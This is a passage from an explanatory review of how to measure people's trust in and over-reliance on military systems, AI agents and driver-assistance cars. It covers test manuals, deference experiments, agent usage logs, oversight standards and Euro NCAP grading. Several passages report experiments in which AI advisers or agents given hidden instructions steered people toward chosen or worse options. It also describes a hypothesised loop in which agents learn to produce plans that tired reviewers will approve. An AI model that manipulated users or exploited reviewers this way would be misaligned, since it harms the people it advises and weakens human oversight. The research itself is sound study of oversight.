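However, the framework treats trust as calibrated when a soldier's *reliance* matches the system's performance. By that definition, a soldier who distrusts an excellent drone but uses it under orders has calibrated trust. Another of the framework's 13 topics, "boundary awareness", avoids this problem because it covers the soldier's knowledge of the system's limits, which a tester can check regardless of the soldier's orders. For example, a soldier who expects the drone to find targets in fog is wrong if the test record shows that it can't.

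DefenseScoop's *DOD issues open call to industry seeking new tools* reports that the CDAO also asked companies for ways to monitor users' trust continuously. The office wanted tests to show whether the evidence justified that trust and whether over-trust was interfering with human judgement and control.

The binding document is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). Its criteria for people and machines include "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system". This criterion refers to confidence rather than trust, and the manual sets no upper limit on it. Read literally, the criterion would have been met by the Patriot crews in 2003, who were highly confident in their system.

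Two other criteria in the manual would have been harder for them to meet. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected range of performance. They must also evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. A crew that accepted a planted false track would do badly on both. The manual therefore covers the dangerous part of over-trust without using the word, but only if testers include unexpected behaviour in the test.

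The manual also calls for "quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of human operators". These may help show when a crew is overloaded, but they are a poor way to establish "confidence" because of the reverse inference problem.

The manual, as issued in December 2024, concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own choices, and generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. It still tells testers to consider "hallucinations", a fault of generative AI. The department says it will update the manual when test procedures for the excluded types mature. Until then, the manual applies to software that learned to recognise tanks from labelled photographs, but not to a planning assistant built on a language model. This is a serious gap, because an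 assistant that writes fluent plans may give officers few clues about which ones are bad.

The February 2025 guidebook likewise leaves generative AI to later editions. It lists trust, trust calibration, automation bias and algorithm aversion among the measures for human team members, and notes that measures of the whole team are incomplete. Its most useful advice is that testers must check whether the team made its decisions for valid reasons as well as whether the result was good, because a test covers few of the situations that a team will meet. For example, a platoon that ignores a drone's warning because the operator was asleep may get the right result, but that is no reason to expect the same result again.

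The same guidebook gives the example of a contractor that is rewarded for making a chemical detector that rarely misses an attack, and so builds one that raises many false alarms. Suppose the detector catches every attack but gives a false alarm for 5% of clean samples, and one sample in 1,000 contains a chemical agent. Only about one alarm in 51 would be real. Soldiers who doubted each alarm would have well-calibrated trust, but ignoring the real one could kill them. The remedy is to change the detector or add a quick second test, rather than to persuade soldiers to trust it.

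CaTE's guidebook came out on 11 April 2025. According to *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), Andrew Mellinger and three colleagues wrote it for people who develop and test lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning, and it emphasizes both the system's trustworthiness and the operator's trust.

In its September 2025 guidebook, which is explicitly "not a directive", the Department of Defense says that a trustworthy system must perform well, be safe, secure, understandable and controllable, and be able to report problems it can't handle. Testers should identify where the system works, where it fails and where its performance is uncertain. Soldiers also need to know about the uncertain conditions, or they may assume that a robot works in snow just because nobody has reported a failure there.

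The department largely leaves differences in individual soldiers' trust to commanders and trainers, and offers ways to measure that trust only "in some cases". It also says that evaluating a team of people and machines takes more than surveys of users' opinions. The guidebook warns more generally about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If a contract rewarded high trust scores, a company could raise them by improving the display without improving the robot.

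### When soldiers have to use the system

Even when testers follow all this advice, soldiers' use of a weapon in a test is a poor measure of their trust in it. The test has to produce data on the weapon, so the plan usually requires soldiers to use it. If 18 soldiers turn up to drop training rounds from a drone, all 18 will use it, including any who distrust it. The same problem applies to the delivery driver who uses the automated driver on an employer's orders.

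Requiring soldiers to use a system in a test is arguably realistic, since soldiers in war also have to use what the army gives them. Even under such an order, soldiers usually still have some decisions to make. The Patriot crews had to operate the Patriot, but by Razin and Alexander's account they could still have stopped both engagements. Testers can measure reliance in these remaining decisions.

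The September guidebook describes three arrangements for human control, and each leaves people different decisions to make. When a human is "in the loop", the system makes recommendations and a person approves or rejects each one, so a tester can score every decision. When a human is "on the loop", the person monitors the system and intervenes if necessary, so the tester can record interventions and missed chances to intervene. When humans are "out of the loop", the system acts without oversight. The main decision left is whether to send it at all, and in an army a commander often makes that decision rather than the soldier who launches the system.

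Suppose two platoons have orders to send a scouting robot into every building before they enter. The robot searches 40 buildings for each platoon and reports that 30 are empty, but six of those reports are wrong. Soldiers may delay entry by ten minutes to watch a building that the robot has reported empty.

| | Platoon A | Platoon B |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings where it used the robot | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
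| "Empty" reports it checked | 9 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Wrong reports it checked | 5 of 6 (83%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Right reports it checked | 4 of 24 (17%) | 7 of 24 (29%) |

Both platoons had to use the robot everywhere, and they checked its reports equally often. But platoon A mostly checked the reports that were wrong, while platoon B's checks were hardly better than random. The tester can see this difference without letting either platoon leave the robot behind. With only six wrong reports per platoon, the difference could easily be due to chance, so a real test would need more wrong reports.

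Another remedy is to let commanders choose whether to use the robot in some missions. Soldiers would first use it in 45 assigned missions, which would supply most of the data on its performance. In another 15, the commander could send either the robot or a patrol, and the patrol would have to be a reasonable option. If commanders chose the robot in 12 of the 15 missions, the true rate could plausibly be from 55% to 93%. The estimate would be even less certain if the same three commanders made all 15 choices, since each commander's decisions are likely to resemble one another. Because these choices show the commander's reliance on the robot, testers should ask the operators separately whether they would have chosen the same way.

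Soldiers can also privately forecast the system's performance before each mission, which can reveal over-trust even when they have no choice about using it. Privacy matters because soldiers may not want to contradict an officer. In the force-on-force exercises, soldiers gave feedback to developers and to the people deciding what to buy, so any soldier who wanted the army to buy a drone had a reason to praise it.

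Combining methods, which researchers call triangulation, is most useful when the results conflict. If a soldier rates a robot 2 out of 5 but never checks its reports, the rating suggests distrust while the activity log suggests trust. In an interview, the soldier might explain that there was no time to check, in which case the unit needs more people or a slower pace, or that the officer ignored every warning they passed on, which is a command problem. Agreement between the methods is less reassuring if they share a source of error. For example, a soldier who wants to impress a watching officer may rate the robot highly, follow its advice and praise it in the interview.

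Testers also need to vary how well the system works, as Mezzacappa and colleagues tried to do with the drones. This is easiest in a simulator. For live robots, the September guidebook recommends "runtime assurance", a simple and predictable program that monitors the autonomous software and takes over if the robot is about to do something unsafe. Testers could then make the robot's navigation worse with less risk of it running someone over. The drawback is that soldiers who know about the safeguard risk less by trusting the robot.

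The most direct test for a system like the Patriot is to plant a few convincing errors in a long exercise and record whether the crew stops the engagement. The crew has to use the system but can reject what it reports. The exercise should also include real missiles that look suspicious, because a crew that cancelled every engagement would avoid shooting down friendly aircraft but wouldn't defend anyone. The errors have to be rare, because crews that expect one in every session will check more carefully than they would in a war.

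## Experiments with AI advice and AI agents

In an exercise for a Patriot crew, testers know which missile track is false because they planted it, but for much of what a language model produces, testers have no record of what is false. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes text in reply to a request. An AI agent uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as searching files, writing code and running it, with little human direction.

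Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to find out why orders fell last year. The agent reads 40 spreadsheets, writes a program and returns a ten-page report. Every figure could be correct and the conclusion still misleading, so the manager can't just mark the report right or wrong. The conclusion may also depend on choices with no single right answer, such as whether to count orders or revenue. The agent may run on a different language model by next month, which would make some of the manager's experience with it out of date.

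Checking is harder too. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that people who approve an agent's overall plan can't catch a mistake in one step, but if they see every step, they may miss the one that matters among hundreds. Suppose a thorough check takes the manager an hour and would find any serious error, and that an undetected error would waste ten hours of work. If 5% of reports contain such an error, checking saves an average of half an hour per report, which is less than the hour it takes. If 20% do, it saves two hours. A tester therefore needs to know how common errors are and how much work they waste before calling an unchecked report over-reliance.

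Experimenters can measure part of the effort of checking an agent's work by timing people as they do it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 employees of a technology company judged whether an agent's finished work was correct. They could answer "yes", "no" or that they had too little information to tell. Without the last option, people who couldn't tell would have had to guess, and the experimenters couldn't have distinguished those guesses from judgements.

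### Willingness to say "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) mainly measured whether people declined to answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that the language model Step 3.5 Flash almost always got wrong, and let some participants get answers from it.

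In Study 1a, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. The AI failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Study 1b used stored answers. There, people without AI declined 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those with it. In the later studies, half the participants earned $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared without participants asking for it.

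| Study | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Participants with AI answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right, so some must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. They were also much more confident. In Study 2, with no money at stake, average confidence was 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without.

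This was expensive for people playing for money. In Study 3, those without AI were right 27% of the time and wrong 32% of the time, and lost about 3 cents on average over the six questions. Those with AI were right 16% of the time and wrong 76% of the time, and lost about 36 cents. Still, playing for money led people to consult the AI on 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27, and to get more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI reduces people's willingness to use their own judgement rather than their ability.

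The experiments are strong evidence that people decline to answer less often when AI advice is available, but weaker evidence that they over-rely on it. With equal rewards and penalties, people gain on average by answering whenever their chance of being right is above 50%, and someone who has found chatbots reliable on popular films could reasonably expect those odds. Marcoccia and colleagues found that newer models, including GPT-5.5, often got every question right except one about an Italian comedy. They argue that people can't have been delegating sensibly because the advice was usually wrong, but this holds only for participants who had reason to suspect it was wrong.

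Testing a group with a mostly accurate AI would show how much of the drop in declining to answer is specific to bad advice, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody has done this. It would also be useful to test a group that receives the same wrong answers from a person. It is unclear whether participants trusted the AI or just found it easier to guess with an answer in front of them.

### A hiring test with missing data

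An agent may work on something that would take a person days, rather than the seconds needed for film trivia. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals use the same agent for 30 minutes on a test that a large US software company had used to hire data scientists. Five were data scientists and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers. They had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, using a dataset that, as the instructions stated, doesn't record who left. This meant inventing a substitute for the missing information and working out what the resulting model could legitimately show.

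An agent given the whole task in one request tends to make a circular model. For example, it might label employees as "leavers" if they work long hours and attend few meetings, then predict those labels from the same two variables. Such a model can reach an accuracy above 90% because it is only recovering the definition used to create the labels, an error called label leakage. Fifteen participants submitted a trained model, and 11 of those models had this error. Leakage is also hard for software to detect. The researchers used a language model to suggest 160 scores and had to correct 15, most of them on the leakage item.

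Ma and colleagues scored the completeness and validity of each participant's work and how well the participant understood it. Participants with high understanding completed 30% of the work on average, compared with 76% for those with low understanding. Two designers submitted complete work but scored zero for understanding. Experts averaged 51% for understanding and novices 22%, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of these experts handed everything to the agent and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

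The time limit may explain much of the conflict between finishing the work and understanding it, since real applicants had several days. The scoring may also have exaggerated this conflict. One data scientist got full marks for understanding after completing 12.5% of the work, which suggests that questions about steps a participant never reached didn't count. If so, people who completed less had fewer chances to lose marks.

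Before the session, participants answered four questions about their trust in AI and their comfort with delegating to it. People with higher trust were more confident in the result (a correlation of .68), more engaged and more satisfied, but their work was not significantly more complete or valid. With 20 people, a correlation has to be around .45 to reach significance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation between trust and the completeness or validity of the work. Trust and expertise also correlated at .51, and only one expert had low trust, so their effects are hard to separate. Ma and colleagues describe their findings as a source of hypotheses.

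One of those hypotheses is important for measurement. The researchers coded how much each participant left to the agent, and this was only weakly related to how much the participant had said they were willing to leave to it, but closely related to how much they finished and understood. A tester who wants to know how people delegate should therefore record the session.

### Randomising which option the agent favours

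Label leakage is a mistake that graders can mark. Scores such as RAIR and RSR depend on this kind of ground truth, which doesn't exist when experts could defend either of two options. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin found a way to measure deference in these cases, meaning how far people choose an option because the agent favours it. All three work with Anthropic, which makes the agent they tested.

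*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect, evaluated an advice programme at a fictional farming cooperative. Participants worked with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, and made five decisions, which are listed in the paper.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
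|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in levels | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Which farms to cover | All members | Only enrolled farms |
| How to weight farms | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | End the programme | Extend it to all farms |

The method has four steps:

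1. The researchers choose decisions in which both options are defensible.
2. For each participant and each decision, a coin flip picks the option that the agent will favour. Participants don't know this.
3. The participant works with the agent, which makes the best honest case for its assigned option, and then decides.
4. The researchers compare how often people choose an option when the agent favours it and when the agent favours the other one.

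According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, the agent had hidden instructions to take a particular side, but also not to falsify data and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

An analyst who agrees with the agent might have chosen the same option anyway. But if the coin decides what the agent recommends, the two groups of analysts should have similar preferences to begin with, and any large difference in their choices must come from the agent. Calling the options A and B, the effect is

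$$\text{effect}=P(\text{choose A}\mid\text{agent favours A})-P(\text{choose A}\mid\text{agent favours B})$$

Suppose the agent favours A for 25 analysts and B for the other 25. In the first group, 22 choose A. In the second, 4 choose A and 21 choose B. The effect is 88% − 16% = 72 percentage points, and the analysts followed the agent in 22 + 21 = 43 of 50 cases, or 86%. The counts are invented, but both results match the trial's averages for the four analytical decisions.

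The 72% figure is the better measure of influence, because an analyst who ignored the agent completely would still match its coin-flip preference half the time. If nobody chose an option just to oppose the agent, its preference determined 72% of the decisions. In the other 28%, the analyst would have chosen the same option regardless, and half of those choices matched the agent's preference by chance, which brings total agreement to 86%.

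The agent's preference on the final recommendation had a smaller, non-significant effect of 17 points (p = .069). However, its preferences on the four earlier decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This makes sense if the agent influenced the conclusion through the analysis, because the cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4% and a different measure or method could move the estimate across that threshold. The prediction came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs testing on new people.

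### Persuaded or just going along

The randomised design can't show why people followed the agent. Analysts count as deferring whether they weighed the agent's arguments and found them convincing or let it proceed because it had already written the code. Participants who had already taken a side were 53 points more likely to switch if the agent favoured the other option than if it agreed with them. The agent therefore did more than make choices for people who had no opinion, but those who switched may have done so because they were persuaded or because it was convenient.

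Participants' explanations don't show whether the agent persuaded them or they went along with it and then needed a justification. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, which people would do in either case. Only 15% mentioned the agent at all. According to KIberblick's headline, the experts followed the agent without noticing, but the trial doesn't show that. Statisticians justifying a method normally give reasons for it rather than name whoever suggested it, and the participants remembered most of their decisions accurately. Still, because so few mentioned the agent, a reader of their explanations would rarely learn how large a part it had played.

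Researchers could separate the two explanations by having the agent use its assigned option without arguing for it. If people followed the agent just as often, its arguments probably had little to do with their choices. Researchers could also give participants a new dataset a week later, with no agent. Those who had been persuaded should still tend to choose the same option.

The method also cannot show that deference did harm, since both options were defensible, or that people defer more to an agent than to a colleague. Evidence of harm comes from a differently designed experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). In it, 233 people made financial or emotional decisions with an AI adviser, and some advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse option. These advisers shifted people's preferences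 towards that option by up to 38 percentage points, yet more than three-quarters of participants called them helpful. People's satisfaction with an adviser is therefore poor evidence that its influence was good.

The Anthropic team also registered its analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. This barely matters for an effect as large as 72 points, but it is a reason for caution about borderline results. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that neither experience nor trust in AI reliably predicted who would be less influenced. A study of 50 people could have detected only a fairly strong relationship, but a tester still could not have used the trust ratings to identify the analysts who would keep to their own view.

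### What usage logs add

Participants in laboratory sessions spend an hour or two on work that isn't their own. Companies that run agents have logs of people using agents for months on work that matters to them. Anthropic, for example, analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. Logs also include people who are hard to interview. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that confidentiality agreements made developers at other firms reluctant to discuss their agents.

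By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action, but users can let it approve everything automatically. According to jc-aiwiki, an online summary of Anthropic's February 2026 report on agent autonomy, new users did this in about 20% of sessions, and users with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40%. No laboratory study has followed people for that many sessions. Anthropic interprets the increase as trust accumulating steadily with experience, according to The Greek Courier's repost of the report, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

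That is plausible, but the same pattern could appear without anyone's trust changing. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically and 80 never do. If 50 of the cautious users stop using the agent before their 750th session and everyone else stays, the share who approve automatically rises from 20% to 40%. To rule this out, analysts would need to follow the same users over time. Even then, users might start approving automatically because they were tired of prompts or had learned to give the agent safer tasks.

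Interruptions are an equally ambiguous measure of trust. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* lists the reasons Anthropic found for them. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in about 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help in 7%. The agent also stops to ask questions, more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. Users may therefore interrupt less because it has already asked.

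Review time could be more informative. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest looking for cases where people spend less time on each review but approve just as often. Suppose a developer spends 40 seconds on each approval in March and 8 in June, and approves 95% of actions in both months. The developer has either become faster at reviewing or stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors, which would distinguish the two. If the developer caught nine out of ten planted errors in March and only four in June, they were reviewing less carefully in June. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and is subject to Goodhart's law.

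Logs are most useful for studying rare events. Tech Digest reports that an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude found signs of "reality distortion" in one of every 1,300. At that rate, a laboratory study of 50 conversations would have about a 4% chance of including at least one.

### Do agents weaken the people who oversee them?

Mitchell and colleagues think that the problem goes deeper than inattentive users. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

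1. Agents make costly mistakes that tests before release and checks of finished output can't reliably catch, so people have to supervise them as they work.
2. Good supervision takes attention, an understanding of what the agent is doing and skill at the task.
3. Current agents produce more than people can read and ask for approval so often that people stop paying attention.
4. People who use agents for a long time also lose skill, because they practise less.
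5. If developers treat users' approvals as evidence of success, tired users will teach agents to produce plans that are easy to approve.
6. So the way companies design agents weakens the oversight that is supposed to make them safe.

The argument builds on an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

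The third step has the best support here. In Ma and colleagues' study, the experts who understood nothing had mostly left the work to the agent, and some experienced developers assume that an agent will do what its plan says. But these people still had their skills and didn't use them.

The fourth step needs evidence collected over months. Mitchell and colleagues cite research reporting that people lose skills after sustained use of AI, and an EEG study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The EEG result is weak evidence about oversight, because a brain that does less work with help may still work normally without it.

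The fifth step is the most speculative, and Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential". Part of it is credible, since people do rate harmful advisers as helpful, but the paper gives no example of an agent that learned from tired reviewers how to exploit them. Mitchell and colleagues also observe that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, which they see as a further loss of human correction. But this would also weaken the loop, because users' careless approvals would have less effect on training.

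The strongest counterevidence comes from the trial in which experts followed the agent 86% of the time. IT之家 reports serious method or coding errors in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. If the two sets of analysts were comparable, an organisation that wants sound analyses should give its staff the agent, even though they will defer to it. The ChatBench workers also did much better with AI than alone. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants relied less on bad advice when a few cents were at stake, so their disengagement was at least partly reversible.

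An AI agent can improve teams' work without improving oversight, though. Suppose ten teams analyse the same question and would split evenly between two defensible methods. If they work independently, there is about a 0.2% chance that all ten choose the same method. If they all use the same agent, which favours one method, and each team follows it 86% of the time, that chance rises to about 22%. A government that saw ten matching reports might treat them as independent confirmations, although each mostly reflected the same agent's preference. The reports could contain fewer errors than usual and still provide little check on the agent.

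Mitchell and colleagues also argue that better explanations would not solve the problem, because people rarely study explanations closely and explanations can increase misplaced trust. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) supports their argument with the finding in its title. The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose include breaks, regular practice without AI and having people record their own view before they see the agent's. Recording a view first uses the two-step protocol as a safeguard, but it may not be enough, since many of the analysts who had already taken a side switched when the agent disagreed. Researchers could test it by repeating the randomised trial and requiring half of the analysts to write down a choice and their reasons before seeing the agent's recommendation. If the safeguard works, the agent's effect on that half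 should fall well below 72 points.

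## Civilian standards and vehicle safety ratings

Safeguards, such as having users record their own view first, have to be tested on people to find out whether they work. But a company can follow most civilian standards on trustworthy AI without testing any users. These standards mostly define terms, list properties that a system should have, or assign duties to the people who oversee it. Only one of the main documents covers how to test people, and it is unfinished.

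The table uses the short names of the bodies responsible. ISO and IEC are international standards organisations, IEEE is an association of engineers, and NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

| Document | What it fixes | Status | Binding? | Measure of trust or reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24028 | Vocabulary, with an overview of trustworthiness | Published 2020 | No | None |
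| ISO/IEC 22989 | Vocabulary | Published 2022 | No | None |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Properties of the system and how organisations manage risk | Published 2023 | No | None |
| IEEE 7001 | Transparency of the system | Published (2021 edition) | No | None |
| NISTIR 8332 | A model of users' trust | 2021 draft, withdrawn 2023 | No | A formula, but no instrument |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Duties of human oversight | Law, with its main duties postponed | Yes | None, although it names automation bias |
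| EN 18229-3 | Duties of human oversight | Draft, July 2026 | No, but meant to support the Act | None in its published scope |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance on human oversight | Draft; public comment closed February 2026 | No | None in its published scope |
| IEEE P3108 | A method for testing people | Draft | No | Advice on using existing measures |

### Definitions and lists of properties

ISO/IEC 22989 defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. Liebherr and colleagues use a similar definition, and both depend on whose expectations are considered. ISO/IEC TR 24028 surveys threats to trustworthiness and ways to reduce them, but as a technical report, it sets no requirements for products to meet.

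Stanton and Jensen (2021), in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, quote two other definitions from engineering standards. Under the first, a computer system is trustworthy if people can justifiably rely on its service, while the second only requires it to perform "as and when required". The second is easier to test because a laboratory can log performance without deciding how much reliance would be justified. Stanton and Jensen write that this second definition encourages developers to list the characteristics a trustworthy system must have.

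"Trust and Artificial Intelligence", a draft NIST report, lists nine properties of a trustworthy AI system: accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability and privacy. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lists seven: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. Under either list, a car can drive well and still be untrustworthy, for example because it uploads its passengers' conversations. But neither list gives weights for combining the properties into one level of trustworthiness, so a tester who wants to check whether people's trust is calibrated still has to pick a property and measure it for a particular task.

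The framework also asks organisations to document who is responsible for what and to define, assess and document their oversight processes, according to the Speeki company blog post *Human oversight in the age of AI agents*. An organisation could do all of this without measuring how often its staff follow wrong advice.

IEEE 7001 is more testable because it sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users and accident investigators. At one of the middle levels, a user can ask the system why it has just done something. A laboratory can check whether a car offers such an explanation, but the level doesn't measure how the explanation affects the passenger. In some experiments, explanations led people to follow wrong advice more often.

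### NIST's withdrawn formula

Stanton and Jensen's report, also known as NISTIR 8332, is the official document that tried hardest to turn users' trust into a quantity. They argue that a system's technical qualities affect trust only as far as the user perceives them. In their formula, the trust of user $u$ in system $s$ for task $a$ is

$$T(u,s,a)=\text{UTP}(u)\times \text{UX}\times\sum_{c=1}^{9}p_c\,s_c$$

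UTP is the user's general readiness to trust AI, and UX is the system's usability score. For each of the nine characteristics, $p_c$ is how much it matters to the user in this situation, and $s_c$ is how sufficient the user thinks it is. The $p_c$ values add up to 1.

Suppose a passenger cares only about accuracy (weighted 0.75) and explainability (weighted 0.25), and rates the automated driver 0.8 for accuracy and 0.4 for explainability. The weighted sum is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. If the passenger's readiness to trust is 0.8 and the usability score is 0.9, trust is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.50. Stanton and Jensen interpret this as the likelihood that the passenger will trust the car with this trip.

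The report presents the formula as an illustration, and the formula isn't ready for use as a measure. The report defines sufficiency as a characteristic's measured value divided by the perceived risk, but doesn't specify what scale to use or how to rate risk. If accuracy is 0.9 and risk is 0.5, sufficiency is 1.8, and the "likelihood" can then exceed 1. The formula also has no term for how well the car drives on a given road, so it could at best predict trust, not show whether that trust is calibrated. This is a particular problem because the report's abstract presents user trust partly as a way to achieve "widespread adoption", which is a reason to raise trust rather than match it to performance.

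NIST withdrew the draft on 4 January 2023. It now keeps the project page as a historical record and describes the work as a foundation for newer research on measuring users' trust in AI.

### Human oversight in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding, comes closest to making over-reliance a legal concern. It covers high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that providers have design and information duties under the article, while deployers (the organisations that use the systems) have operational duties. Providers must enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also enable these people to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation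 bias.

People can be aware of automation bias and still fail to resist it. Suppose a company adds a banner to its hiring software saying that the AI may be wrong. In a quiz, 95% of recruiters agree that they might rely on it too much. But when a tester plants bad recommendations, the recruiters follow 60% of them, the same as before the banner. The company has arguably done what the article asks without reducing over-reliance. The US military's test manual is stricter on this point, because it requires testers to evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm.

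According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

European standards bodies are writing a standard to support the article. If the EU formally recognises it, companies that follow it will be legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers. In February 2026, VDE expected Part 1 of a new standard, EN 18229, to turn the duties into engineering and governance measures. The work now has a separate Part 3, and BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists a draft dated 30 July. CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes Part 3 as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for any sector. Because the document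 has to suit both a recruiter who has a week to decide and a nurse who has a minute, it would be hard to set a single limit on over-reliance in it.

A parallel international document, ISO/IEC 42105, offers guidance on how people control and monitor AI systems but sets no requirements that an organisation could breach. ISO/IEC (2025) registered it as a draft international standard in November 2025.

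### A standard for testing people

IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Design of Human Subjects Studies in Human-Robot Interaction* (P3108) outlines how researchers can design an experiment, choose and describe participants, and use and document existing questionnaires and other measures. *Call for Reviewers* (Bagchi, 2026) described a document of 65 to 70 pages that the group planned to submit to IEEE for publication this year.

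Good documentation practice could solve common but serious problems, such as laboratories rewording items on the Jian scale without reporting the change. IEEE's working group also covers what researchers should report about participants' training and expertise, which matters because a novice and an experienced operator may trust the same robot for different reasons.

P3108 won't by itself create a shared benchmark, because it covers all kinds of research on people and robots, and laboratories can ignore a recommended practice. Article 14 requires companies to deal with over-reliance but doesn't specify a test for it. Companies could use P3108 to run such a test, but it doesn't oblige them to.

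### How Euro NCAP grades assisted driving

The AI Act leaves cars mostly to separate vehicle rules, and car testers have gone further. Many new cars can keep their speed, distance and lane position on a motorway, but the driver still has to watch the road and remains responsible. If the driver relies on the car to drive itself, one mistake by the car can cause a crash.

Euro NCAP is a European programme that tests new cars and publishes the results for buyers. Its *Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) grades driver-assistance systems separately from a car's star rating. The table shows how the protocol would score an imaginary car whose system is called "Highway Companion".

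| Part | What earns points | Maximum | Example car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer information | A modest name, accurate advertising, a quick start guide and a clear handbook | 25 | 20 |
| System status | Showing the driver how much help the car is giving | 25 | 25 |
| Driver monitoring | Detecting hands off the wheel, distraction and phone use | 25 | 14 |
| Driving collaboration | Letting the driver steer without a struggle | 25 | 23 |
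| **Driver engagement** | **Sum of the four parts above** | **100** | **82** |
| **Vehicle assistance** | **Controlling speed, distance and steering well** | **100** | **90** |
| **Safety backup** | **Coping with blocked sensors, unresponsive drivers and imminent collisions** | **100** | **75** |

The laboratory starts with what buyers learn about the system before they drive. A name that includes "assist" earns 10 points and a neutral one earns 5, while names that include "auto" or "pilot" earn neither. The example car gets 5 points for its name and the full 15 for its advertising, guide and handbook. It gets all 25 points for system status because its display always shows which functions are on and it signals when they change.

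Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), the manufacturer describes what the car's driver monitoring can detect, and the laboratory checks a sample of those claims. The protocol defines a long distraction as a single look away from the road lasting 3 to 4 seconds, and short distraction usually as several looks away that total 10 seconds within a 30-second period. A car that normally warns after 3 seconds may wait up to 4.5 seconds when assistance is on.

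Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) specifies how test drivers look away from the road. To check a warning for long distraction, the driver watches the road for four seconds and then looks at a randomly chosen place, such as the glovebox, until the warning comes or five seconds have passed. The driver either turns their head within 0.48 seconds (an "owl" movement) or shifts mainly their eyes within 0.16 seconds (a "lizard" movement). They also wear a randomly chosen accessory that covers part of the face.

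The example car scores 6 points for detecting every kind of long distraction and 4 for detecting most short distractions. It scores 0 of 8 for phone use, which it doesn't detect, and 0 of 5 for hands off the wheel, which it doesn't detect reliably. It also earns a 4-point bonus for switching assistance off for the rest of the journey after three distractions within 30 minutes, which brings its total to 14.

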